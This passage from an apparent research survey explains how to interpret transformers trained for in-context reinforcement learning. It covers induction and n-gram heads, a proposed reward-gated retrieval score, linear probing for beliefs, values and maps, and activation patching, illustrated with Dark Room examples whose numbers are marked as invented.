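In the experiments, with k = 2 and five possible tokens, standard two-layer transformers developed this circuit. Their layer-1 heads copied the tokens one and two places back, and the layer-2 head spread its attention over full and partial matches. The problems were small and synthetic, but the results suggest caution when scoring heads on episode histories. If a model stores the row and column of a square separately, a head might give some weight to other squares in the same row. A score that counted only exact matches would be low for such a head, even though the head could be generalising from limited experience.

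### How in-context learning appears and fades

Muşat and colleagues also worked out how training builds an induction head in a simplified transformer. Only three quantities end up mattering: how strongly layer 1 attends to the previous position, how strongly layer 2 matches the current item with what layer 1 retrieved, and how strongly the output copies what layer 2 retrieved. These quantities correspond to three parameters in an earlier model by Gautam Reddy. Muşat and colleagues proved that the quantities develop in reverse order, starting with the output copying.

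Initially, both layers simply average over the context. That average contains a weak signal about the correct label, which the output weights learn to use. Layer 2 then gets a training signal to attend to the correct label, and once it does, layer 1 quickly learns to retrieve the previous item more cleanly. With N item-label pairs in the context, the output weights develop in time proportional to N, but the whole induction head takes time proportional to N². If the same scaling held for episode histories, increasing the context from one episode to four would make the head take 16 times as long to form. However, the proof makes strong assumptions, including that weights start at zero and items share no features.

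Training data also affect whether in-context learning appears. Muşat and colleagues cite work by Stephanie Chan and others, who found that in-context learning depends on features typical of language: items that occur in bursts, a few very common concepts alongside many rare ones, and variety among the examples of each concept. Muşat and colleagues suggest that bursts help by bringing related items closer together, which shortens the effective context. An agent in Dark Room often revisits a square within a few steps, so its history has bursts too.

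In-context learning can disappear later in training. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two labelled handwritten characters followed by a third to label. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third, and each class kept the same label throughout training. The model could therefore read the answer from the context or learn it in its weights.

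Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the context to test whether the model was using those labels or ones it had memorised. Early in training, the model followed the swapped labels, as an in-context learner should. Between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it shifted to the memorised labels. But it could give a memorised label only if that label appeared in the context, next to either character. They call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

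During this switch, the layer-1 heads changed from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, while the layer-2 induction heads hardly changed. Singh and colleagues showed this by combining weights from different checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Using the final layer-2 weights at every earlier checkpoint reproduced the model's behaviour over almost all of training, except at the very beginning. When they instead froze layer 1 at a given checkpoint, the behaviour stopped changing from that point on.

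This experiment requires checkpoints from earlier in training. The final model alone would also be misleading, because it contains heads that look much like the original induction heads but belong to a different strategy. Yin and Steinhardt also saw heads change roles in language models, where many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined. In those models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Researchers should therefore save checkpoints often, especially early in training. Olsson and colleagues had 200 checkpoints for each small model but only 14 or 15 for each large one, which they list as a weakness of their evidence.

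A model could also use a mixed strategy in Dark Room. The room's layout never changes, so the model could use the history only to identify the goal and then follow a route stored in its weights. Changing what the moves do, for example so that "up" moves the agent right, would be a test comparable to swapping labels. A model that copies successful actions from its history would adapt, while one with memorised routes would go the wrong way. Running the test on every checkpoint would show whether the balance between these strategies shifts during training.

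Singh and colleagues also made in-context learning last by using the same image of a character in the context and as the query, instead of two images from the same class. A grid world already has this property, since a square looks the same on every visit, but this does not guarantee that in-context reinforcement learning will last.

### N-gram heads in algorithm distillation

*N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) built these heads into an algorithm-distillation model rather than relying on training to produce them. The researchers added a layer with a fixed attention rule that finds earlier places in the history matching the most recent tokens and attends to what came next. In this layer, the model learns how to use the retrieved information but not where to attend. Each token contained the previous action, its reward and the current state, and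 the researchers tried matching on the whole token and on the state alone.

One study compared a model with n-gram heads to ordinary algorithm distillation on goals that neither had seen in training. Because results in this field vary a lot with settings such as the learning rate, the study tried many random settings and reported the expected best score after a given number of tries. In a Dark Room with 50-step episodes, both models were trained on 60 of the 80 possible goals with 1,000 learning histories. The model with n-gram heads needed just over 20 tries to find the best settings, while ordinary algorithm distillation needed more than 400. With only 10 training goals, neither model could generalise.

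In Key-to-Door, they trained on 100 of about 6,500 possible tasks. The n-gram model performed nearly optimally, while the ordinary model levelled off well below it. The headline claim is that n-gram heads reduce the necessary data by a factor of 27. The n-gram model's training set contained

750 histories × 200 episodes × 50 steps = 7.5 million transitions

and Zisman and colleagues estimate that Laskin and colleagues used

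2,048 histories × 2,000 episodes × 50 steps = 204.8 million

for a similar result. But Laskin and colleagues may not have needed all of their data, and both sums assume that every episode ran to its maximum length, although an episode ends as soon as the agent opens the door. The failure of the ordinary model on the smaller dataset is better evidence for the benefit than the exact factor.

The method also worked with images from a three-dimensional environment called Miniworld. The pixels in two views of the same place rarely match exactly, so another network first converted each image into a 4 by 4 grid of codes, and two images matched only if all 16 codes agreed. In the Miniworld version of Dark Room, Zisman and colleagues also trained models with the matches shuffled, so that the head attended to the wrong places. These models scored 0.51, about the same as the 0.52 of models without the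 extra layer. In other searches in that environment, models with correct matches scored between 0.67 and 0.76, so the benefit probably came from the matching rather than the additional weights. Matching on longer runs of tokens made no clear difference, which makes sense in a task where the result of a move depends only on the current state and the action.

These experiments show that looking up earlier visits is useful for in-context reinforcement learning, at least when data are scarce, but not that ordinary distilled models learn to do it. The large benefit could even mean that ordinary models fail to develop such heads from small datasets, or develop them slowly. Finding out would require scoring the heads of ordinary models. The built-in head gives every match the same weight, whether or not a reward followed, so the rest of the network has to separate good actions from bad ones.

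### A score for reward-gated retrieval

An induction score for episode histories has to include the reward because the head of interest finds earlier visits to the current state and copies the action taken there only if a reward followed. The score below is one way to adapt the method and is not an established measure.

Suppose that each context token holds a whole transition. For transition i, let wᵢ be the head's attention weight from the query token, and let cᵢ be its copying strength. To find cᵢ, take the transition's value vector, multiply it by the head's output matrix, and pass the result through the model's final linear map. This gives the amount that one unit of attention adds to the score of each action. Then cᵢ is the amount added to the action in transition i, minus the average amount added to the other actions. The contribution of transition i is

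uᵢ = wᵢ cᵢ

and the score for the head is

G = ū(same state, reward) − max[ ū(same state, no reward), ū(other state, reward) ]

where ū is the average contribution of all transitions of that type. A head gets a high score only if it copies actions from rewarded visits to the current state more than it copies from unrewarded visits, and also more than it copies rewarded actions from elsewhere.

In the following example, the agent starts in the centre of Dark Room and the goal is one square to the right. After six transitions, a new episode begins with the agent back in the centre. The attention weights are invented.

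| Transition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | centre | above centre | centre | goal | goal | centre |
| Action | up | down | right | stay | left | down |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights X (invented) | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Weights Y (invented) | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Weights Z (invented) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

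Weights X are higher for the rewarded visit to the centre, weights Y for all visits to the centre, and weights Z for all rewards. The next table gives the scores of five imaginary heads with these weights. Each head that copies an action has a copying strength of 2.

| Weights | Actions the head copies | Same state, reward | Same state, no reward | Other state, reward | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
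| X | All | 1.40 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 1.24 |
| X | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | All | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Y | Only rewarded ones | 0.64 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Z | All | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |

For the head with weights X that copies every action, the rewarded visit contributes 0.70 × 2 = 1.40. The two unrewarded visits contribute 0.12 and 0.16, an average of 0.14, and the reward for staying on the goal contributes 0.16. So G = 1.40 − 0.16 = 1.24.

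Heads with identical attention weights can behave differently, so an attention map alone cannot show which heads select actions by reward. One head with weights X copies no action. It might carry other information, such as the goal's position, or have no effect. Another head, with weights Y, does select by reward, because its value vectors carry the action only when there was a reward. Someone who saw only the attention weights would probably choose X as the reward-sensitive pattern and dismiss Y.

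In practice, a researcher would average G over many histories in which every action earns the reward equally often and the rewarded visit occurs at different points. Otherwise, a head that always favours "right", or always attends to the third transition, could score highly. Attention to the query token should count towards the total of 1, so that a head that barely attends to the history scores low.

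### Token formats and delayed rewards

In the example, each token holds both the state and the action, so the model needs only one attention layer to find an earlier visit to a state. In Zisman and colleagues' format, the action taken in a state appears in the next token, together with its reward. The model therefore needs a previous-token head to copy the earlier state into that token, as in an ordinary induction circuit. The induction head can still give more weight to rewarded actions, since the token it reads contains the reward.

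When states, actions and rewards are separate tokens, an ordinary induction head would copy good and bad actions alike. It would match the current state to an earlier occurrence and copy the action from the next token, but in a causal transformer that position cannot receive information about the reward, which comes later. To copy only rewarded actions, the model could collect the state and action at the reward token and read them from there, or it could find the reward first and use its position to direct attention to the right action. Either route involves more steps than a plain induction circuit.

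Delayed rewards cause the same difficulty in every format. A move that takes the agent from three squares away to two gets no reward, and its token comes before the eventual reward, so it cannot encode that the route succeeded. The model can credit that move only at the rewarded position or later. G does not measure this later credit assignment, or the attention between stored transitions that matters in some maze models. Measuring attention from each rewarded position back to the earlier moves of the same episode would be a useful addition.

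### From attention to use

A high score makes a head a candidate, which can then be tested by removing the head. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) does this in language models with up to a billion parameters. It selects the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest copying scores and sets their outputs to zero, leaving the attention weights unchanged. It then repeats this with an equal number of random heads for comparison, because removing any part of a network may do some damage.

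A model with 16 heads is small enough for a researcher to remove each head in turn and compare the results. If a head performs reward-gated retrieval, removing it should make the rewarded action less likely when the history contains a rewarded visit to the current state. The removal should have much less effect on a matched history with that reward erased. An equal effect on both would suggest that the head does something more general, such as tracking the agent's position.

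If two heads do the same job, removing either one alone could have little effect. Olsson and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their ablations. A 16-head model has only 120 pairs of heads, few enough to test them all.

A head with a low score can still matter, because G counts only what the head adds directly to the action scores. In Singh and colleagues' final model, the layer-1 heads were essential, but almost all of their effect passed through other heads. Cutting the direct connections from layer 1 to the output reduced accuracy only from 98.7% to 98.5% on sequences that tested the mixed strategy. Blocking layer 1's contribution to the layer-2 keys reduced it to 57.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

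## Probing for beliefs, values and maps

To check whether a transformer represents a variable, such as a running estimate of where the goal is, researchers usually fit a linear probe, which is a linear model trained to read that variable from the network's activations. Attention weights and copying scores show where a head gets its information, but not what a position holds after several heads and feed-forward layers have added to it. Researchers have probed maze-solving transformers for position and value, and agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban for plans. Each rival explanation of behaviour in Dark Room implies that a particular variable should be readable from the activations.

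### Fitting a probe

The researcher picks a variable with a definite true value y at every step, for example the column of the goal square. They run the frozen model on many histories and store the residual stream h at one layer and one token position. The probe's prediction is

ŷ = w · h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h. Linear regression chooses w and b to make the squared error as small as possible. The usual score on new data is

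R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of y. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. A probe that does worse than the average has a negative score. For variables with a few separate values, researchers fit a classifier instead and report its accuracy.

Researchers repeat the probing at every layer, because the variable may become readable only partway through the network. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a six-layer transformer trained on goal-directed behaviour in a grid world, without subgoal labels. Probes for the current subgoal were right about 30% of the time in the earlier layers and about 50% from the middle onwards. The choice of token also matters. The query token is the natural one to probe in an algorithm-distillation model, but the decision-pretrained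 transformer reads the query state first, so there it is the last context token.

The test data should come from tasks that the probe was not fitted on. Neighbouring steps share nearly all of their history, so a probe tested on randomly chosen steps can do well just because their histories closely match ones it was fitted on. In Dark Room, this means holding out some goals and checking that a probe for the goal's row and column places them correctly. A probe that gives each goal square a separate score cannot be tested this way, because it has no training examples for the held-out squares.

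### Controls, and how distance can pass for value

A high score can come from the probe itself or from the model's input. Four comparisons help to rule this out:

- **Shuffled labels.** The researcher reassigns the true values at random and refits the probe. The score on new data should fall to about 0 or below.
- **Raw inputs.** A probe fitted directly to the model's input shows how much was readable before the model did anything. The agent's coordinates are part of every Dark Room observation, so a probe for position would succeed trivially. For variables that depend on the past, the comparison needs the whole history as well as the current token.
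- **An untrained network.** Random weights can preserve a history well enough for a probe to read it.
- **Correlated variables.** The probe may be reading something that merely rises and falls with the target.

Distance to the goal is a good example of a correlated variable. Suppose that an agent knows where the goal is, d moves away, and has n steps left in the episode. It walks there and stays, collecting a reward of 1 at every step from the d-th to the n-th. With γ = 0.9, the value of its state is

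V = 10 × (0.9^(d−1) − 0.9^n)

| Distance to goal | Value with 20 steps left | Value with 8 steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.78 | 4.70 |
| 4 | 6.07 | 2.99 |
| 6 | 4.69 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 3.57 | 0.48 |

A probe can appear to decode value from a residual stream that contains the distance d but not the value V. If a researcher collects activations from such a hypothetical model only at the start of episodes, the best probe is roughly V = 9.04 − 0.70d, with an R² of 0.99. With eight steps left, the same probe overestimates every value by about 3, and its R² drops to −2.85.

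Varying the time left is still not a complete test. The formula is a distance term minus a time term, so if the model stored the two terms separately, the probe could do the subtraction itself. Estimates that depend on the agent's experience are harder for a probe to compute from distance and time. If the model runs Q-learning on its context, an action the agent has never tried keeps an estimate of 0, however close to the goal it leads. The researcher can therefore compare tried and untried moves that end at the same distance from the goal. The researcher can also subtract the part of the true values that distance predicts and probe for the remainder.

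### Belief states in the residual stream

The true belief state is easiest to calculate when the researcher has designed the process that generates the data. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens. Let η be the observer's belief, written as a row of probabilities over the hidden states, and let T(x) be the matrix of probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one state to another. After seeing x, the new belief is

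η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the probabilities sum to 1.

One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Before any tokens, the observer gives each of the three stages a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. Either the process was at its "1" stage (weight 1/3) or it was at the random stage and emitted a 1 (weight 1/6). The observer now believes that the random bit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next token is 0, the observer splits its belief evenly between the fixed 0 and the fixed 1. A 0 and a 1 are then equally likely, just as at the beginning, but the two beliefs differ. If the next token is a 1, the observer will know exactly where the process is, whereas a 1 at the beginning left two possibilities.

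Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, with four layers and one attention head per layer, to predict the next token of such processes. For a process called Mess3, with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. A linear map from the final residual stream reproduced the pattern. The map also worked on new data when fitted to only 20% of the examples. When they shuffled the beliefs, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it.

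In Mess3, next-token probabilities preserve the arrangement of the beliefs, so a model that tracked only those probabilities would look the same as one that tracked beliefs. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. A linear map could not recover these beliefs from any single layer, but it could from all the layers combined. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The researchers had fitted the map to the beliefs, so the 0.95 partly reflects that fitting, but next-token probabilities alone could not have produced so close a match.

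Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network performs Bayesian updates. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) offers an account of what attention can do. Because a head copies information from each earlier token separately, the contributions add up:

belief ≈ prior + Σ (belief from one token alone − prior)

Each term is the belief that one past token would produce if it were the only observation, carried forward to the present. This formula closely matched the intermediate activations when the process's settings were in a middle range.

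The same idea gives a testable prediction in Dark Room. With 81 equally likely goals, exact updating after unrewarded visits to 20 different squares gives each visited square a probability of 0 and each other square 1/61, or 0.0164. The additive rule gives 0.0029 for each visited square and 0.0154 for each of the others. If the agent visits a square twice, the rule subtracts that square's prior probability twice, and the result can be negative. A researcher could compute both versions and test which fits the activations better on histories with many repeat visits.

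Pretrained language models show belief states too. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models 20,000-letter sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most designed for the study. Predictions improved rapidly for the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. They fitted probes to 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested them on the other 4,000. The best R² for each combination of model and process ranged from 0.83 to 0.99.

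In Qwen3.5-9B, the model that Balcells and colleagues present in most detail, the activation at each position has 4,096 numbers, so a probe fitted to 1,000 examples has more weights than examples. Such a probe could fit even shuffled labels perfectly, so it has to be scored on held-out positions. With shuffled beliefs, that score was extremely low. Balcells and colleagues could also use activations on one process's sequence to decode the beliefs suited to a different process, and they did so better than the true beliefs for the first process would have allowed. The activations therefore also hold information that is not specific to the process. The models predicted less well than their activations allowed. Qwen's outputs were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five tokens, although beliefs based on the whole sequence could be decoded from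 its activations.

### Agents that match Bayes-optimal ones

Unlike token prediction, a bandit task requires decisions, and these determine what the agent learns. A Bayes-optimal agent gets the highest possible expected return given the prior probabilities of the tasks, taking into account the benefit of exploring. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits whose optimal solutions they could calculate. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents.

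Mikulik and colleagues then trained small nonlinear networks to translate the internal states of each kind of agent into those of the other. They could recover the Bayes-optimal state from the trained agent's state, and the recovered state gave nearly the same outputs. The opposite translation sometimes failed, and they suspect this is because the trained agents keep unnecessary detail. In a coin-flipping task, for instance, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the optimal agent reaches the same state after both, but the recurrent network may not.

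For bandits, the states of untrained networks often translated about as well as those of trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because random recurrent networks tend to give every history its own state, which in effect memorises the input. A nonlinear translator can then compute the counts from that state. The stronger evidence for a match is therefore that the translated states also produced the right outputs. A linear probe can compute less than a nonlinear translator, but it needs the same comparison with an untrained network.

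The match with Bayes-optimal agents also depends on training. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports that changes to meta-training produce agents that, unlike Bayes-optimal ones, are sensitive to risk or to unfamiliar situations. Algorithm distillation trains a model to imitate a learner rather than maximise reward, so the most useful belief would cover the source agent's stage of learning as well as the goal's location.

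For transformers that learn from transitions, the evidence so far is mostly behavioural. *Vintix II* (2026) shows that a decision-pretrained model's action distribution narrows as its context grows from 0 to 500 transitions. This is consistent with posterior sampling, but also with almost any model that grows more certain with experience. *Heuristic Transformer* (2025) describes a separate network that infers a belief about the rewards and supplies it to the transformer as an extra input. The combined model outperformed an ordinary decision-pretrained transformer in Dark Room and other environments. The ordinary model may not form a good enough belief by itself, though the extra network and training could also explain the improvement.

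### Maps that form in context

A planner needs to know which places are connected. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B the sequence of words visited by a random walk between neighbours. They averaged the activations for each word over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid.

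They measured the change with Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Low energy means that neighbours have similar activations. (Energy is also 0 if every word has the same activation, so the researchers repeated the analysis with standardised activations.) The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming valid next words. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it.

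When the days of the week were put on a ring in scrambled order, the usual weekly ring still dominated the activations, and the new ring appeared in weaker directions. A plot of only the two strongest directions would not have shown the new ring.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a reply from 2026, gives a simpler explanation. In a random walk, any word that followed "apple" earlier is a valid next word when "apple" appears again, so an induction circuit can solve the task without a map. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, while removing 32 random heads left it at about 0.85. Removing the induction heads left the grid intact, but removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads eliminated it and reduced accuracy to about 0.30.

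Previous-token heads can produce a map as a by-product because the previous word in a walk is always a neighbour. For example, if four squares in a row are represented by unit vectors at right angles to one another, every pair is equally far apart. Adding to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors changes the squared distances from the first square to the second, third and fourth to 0.5, 2.5 and 4. In the reply's simulation, one such step turned 16 random vectors into a recognisable grid. This does not fully explain Llama's behaviour, since its previous-token heads are active from the start but the grid appears late.

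A probe could find a map of the environment in a model trained on episode histories even if the model never plans. In Dark Room, for example, consecutive states are always the same square or neighbouring squares, so a single previous-token head could make the room's layout appear in the activations.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use such maps. They call a representation "inert" if it can be decoded but plays no causal role in the response. Four open-weight models reliably continued a walk when it was part of their own response, but struggled when it came in the user's message and they had to answer afterwards, even though the map was equally clear in both cases. In a harder test, the models saw a walk followed by examples of a rule such as "two squares down", and had to apply the rule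 to a new word. Accuracy reached only about 40% on a 4 by 4 grid. Some of the models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the difficulty was not just in learning the rule.

### World models of Atari games

Some networks are explicitly trained to learn a map or simulation. A world model is a network trained to predict how an environment will change, often so that an agent can practise inside the model. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a ten-layer transformer. DIAMOND generates images by removing noise step by step. Zhang fitted probes to 10,000 frames per game, taking the true positions from the game's memory. The best linear scores for Breakout were as follows.

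| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | over 0.99 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |

The near-perfect paddle and score results are weak evidence that the models learned anything, because a probe could already read both from the pixels. The ball position results are better evidence, but in IRIS, probing the image tokenizer already gave 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, so the transformer added only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly handles changes over time, which a probe on a single frame could miss.

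Zhang also moved the activations in IRIS along each probe's direction,

h′ = h + αŵ

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. The change grew almost in proportion to the size of the shift, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. However, larger shifts in most directions would probably disturb the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure also ignores whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

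Decoding the ball's position from a model is far from showing that the model simulates its environment accurately. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), another probing study, concludes that current training objectives for world models do not recover an environment's true dynamics. Neither study concerns in-context learning, because the models learn their environment in their weights.

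### Variables to probe in Dark Room

A distilled model's history is fully recorded, so researchers can calculate the variable that each explanation relies on.

| Variable | Explanation | How to calculate it | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last rewarded square | Return to a rewarded place | Search the context backwards | The belief, after any reward |
| Stage of learning | Imitate a stage | Use the episode number in the source agent's full record | Reward rate in the context |
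| Posterior over goals | Act on a belief | Put everything on a rewarded square, or share it equally among squares not yet ruled out | Visit counts |
| Q-values | Update values | Run Q-learning on the context with a fixed α, γ and number of passes | Distance to the goal |
| Result of each move | Plan with a map | Apply the room's rules | The agent's coordinates |

The analysis should also include visit counts, both as a control and because a model could explore by avoiding squares it has already visited. All variables except the stage of learning and the result of each move should be calculated from the transitions still in the context. When probing for the stage of learning, it helps to compare early and late histories with the same number of rewards, since otherwise a probe could rely on the reward rate alone.

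A linear probe at one position in one layer also could not recover every possible posterior over the 81 squares exactly. The probabilities sum to 1, which leaves 80 independent numbers, but the residual stream in Laskin and colleagues' standard model has only 64 dimensions. Shai and colleagues expect compressed beliefs in larger tasks for the same reason. In Dark Room, a more realistic target is the probability that the goal is on each of the squares the agent could reach with its next move, or the total probability on each side of the agent. A researcher could also combine activations from several layers, as Shai and colleagues did.

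Separate probes should be fitted at several context lengths, because certainty grows with the length of the history. If the agent has found no reward, each remaining square has a probability of 1/61 after 20 squares are ruled out and 1/21 after 60. A probe fitted to all lengths together could therefore score well just by decoding the token's position, and fitting at one length prevents this. The format of the information may also change. In Balcells and colleagues' experiment, the decoded beliefs were coarser near the beginning of the sequence, and Park and colleagues saw activations reorganise suddenly as the context grew. Testing a probe fitted after 20 transitions on activations after 60 would show whether the model uses the same format at both lengths.

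### What a successful probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that a variable is linearly readable, but not that the model computed it for a purpose or uses it to choose actions. Wu and colleagues, for example, decoded beliefs equally well from models with different decision rules. A failed linear probe is also inconclusive. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that perfectly solves the task in which a third bit depends on two random bits, although its belief states are not linearly represented.

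In Dark Room, even a perfect score for the posterior could come from a plain record of visits. Suppose that the agent has visited k different squares without a reward. The probability that the goal is on square j is then

pⱼ = (1 − vⱼ) / (81 − k)

where vⱼ is 1 if the agent has visited the square and 0 if not. For any fixed k, this is a linear function of the visit record, so a probe can convert one into the other. Shuffled labels would not reveal the problem, and an untrained network would reveal it only if it happened to preserve the visits.

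Histories that mask the reward at a visited square can distinguish a belief from a record of visits. The probe's estimate for that square should stay close to its estimate for an unvisited square if the activations hold a belief, and should fall to about 0 if they hold only a record of visits. The probe needs to be fitted on histories without masking, because otherwise it could learn to combine a visit record with separate information about which rewards were hidden.

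## Activation patching and ablation

To test whether a model uses the information a probe recovers, researchers change something inside the model and see how the output changes. The ablations of induction heads did this by removing the heads. Activation patching instead replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input. Researchers have patched activations in a chess-playing network, but most practical advice on these methods comes from work on language models.

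### The procedure

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of a model. In the first, the model processes a clean input, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, it processes a corrupted input, such as "The Colosseum is in". In the third, it processes the corrupted input again, but the researcher replaces one activation with the saved clean version. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activation carried information about the landmark.

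Matched histories can serve as the two inputs. Take the shortened Dark Room episode from before, in which the agent visits square A (right of the centre) and later square B (below the centre), and then starts a new episode in the centre. The clean history has its only reward at A and the corrupted history has it at B. A model that returns to the last rewarded place goes right after the clean history and down after the corrupted one, so a suitable measure is

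D = logit(right) − logit(down)

where a logit is an action's score before the softmax. Suppose that D is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in the patched run. (These numbers are invented.) Zhang and Nanda's normalised score is then

(D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted) = (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 75%

so the patch restored three quarters of the difference. The researcher should first check that the two histories really do lead to different actions. The value-updating model in the earlier example goes up after both, which would leave nothing to restore.

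In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise starting with large pieces of the model, usually the whole residual stream at one position and layer. The table gives invented results for a four-layer model with one token per transition. The reward tokens are the two transitions that entered A and B, and they are patched at the same time.

| Residual stream patched | D, reward tokens patched | D, query token patched |
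|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 3.0 (100%) | −1.0 (0%) |
| After layer 1 | 3.0 (100%) | −1.0 (0%) |
| After layer 2 | 0.0 (25%) | 2.0 (75%) |
| After layer 3 | −1.0 (0%) | 3.0 (100%) |
| After layer 4 | −1.0 (0%) | 3.0 (100%) |

In this model, layer 2 moves most of the information about the reward to the query token and layer 3 moves the rest. The results in the top and bottom rows are a useful check on the code. They hold for any model, because the inputs differ only at the reward tokens and the model reads out the action only at the query token. Patching only one reward token before layer 1 would have given the model a history with two rewarded squares or none, rather than the clean history.

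The researcher next patches the output of each head in layers 2 and 3 at the query token. Suppose one head in layer 2 restores most of the difference. It might raise the score for "right" directly, or it might write the goal's location, which a head in layer 3 then uses. Path patching can distinguish these cases by letting the patched output reach only one later component, while every other component receives the corrupted version. Laskin and colleagues' standard model has 96 pairs of heads in different layers. Testing the query, key and value inputs separately gives 288 connections, which is few enough to test them all.

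### Choosing the difference and the measure

Patching traces only what differs between the two inputs. Patching between the histories above could show where a model stores the rewarded square, but not where it stores the effect of each move, which is the same in both. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend small differences between inputs when exploring and a wider range of inputs when checking a proposed circuit.

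Patching results can depend on which token is changed. Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found three heads that copy the correct name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", single-head patching detected at most one of these heads. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method detected all three. Tests on episode histories could reasonably move the reward in one set and the agent's current square in another.

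The measured effect of a patch also depends on the metric. If right and down were the only available moves, the invented values of D would give "right" a probability of 0.95 in the clean run, 0.27 in the corrupted run and 0.88 in the patched run. The patch would then restore about 90% of the difference in probability, compared with 75% of the difference in D. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer logit differences because each component adds to the residual stream, and the logits are roughly a linear function of that sum.

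Measuring probabilities can also miss heads that work against the correct answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so a harmful head could hardly lower it further. With probability as the metric, they missed one of two known harmful heads that the logit difference detected.

The logit difference can also make a patch look partly successful when it has only destroyed the model's preference between the two moves. Such a patch would give D = 0, which counts as 25% restored in the example. The table gives the same value for the reward tokens after layer 2. A researcher would need to look at the two logits separately to see whether the patch had raised the logit for "right" or only lowered the one for "down".

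### Sufficient and necessary activations

So far the patches have gone from the clean run into the corrupted one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. This tests whether the clean activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run and tests whether the clean ones are necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two methods can give very different results.

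Suppose one head supplies the goal's location, another supplies the agent's position, and a later layer needs both to choose a move. If the corrupted history changes both facts, denoising one head at a time won't reveal that either matters, because restoring one alone doesn't restore the behaviour. Noising reveals both, because corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If instead two heads supply the goal's location and either is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other still works.

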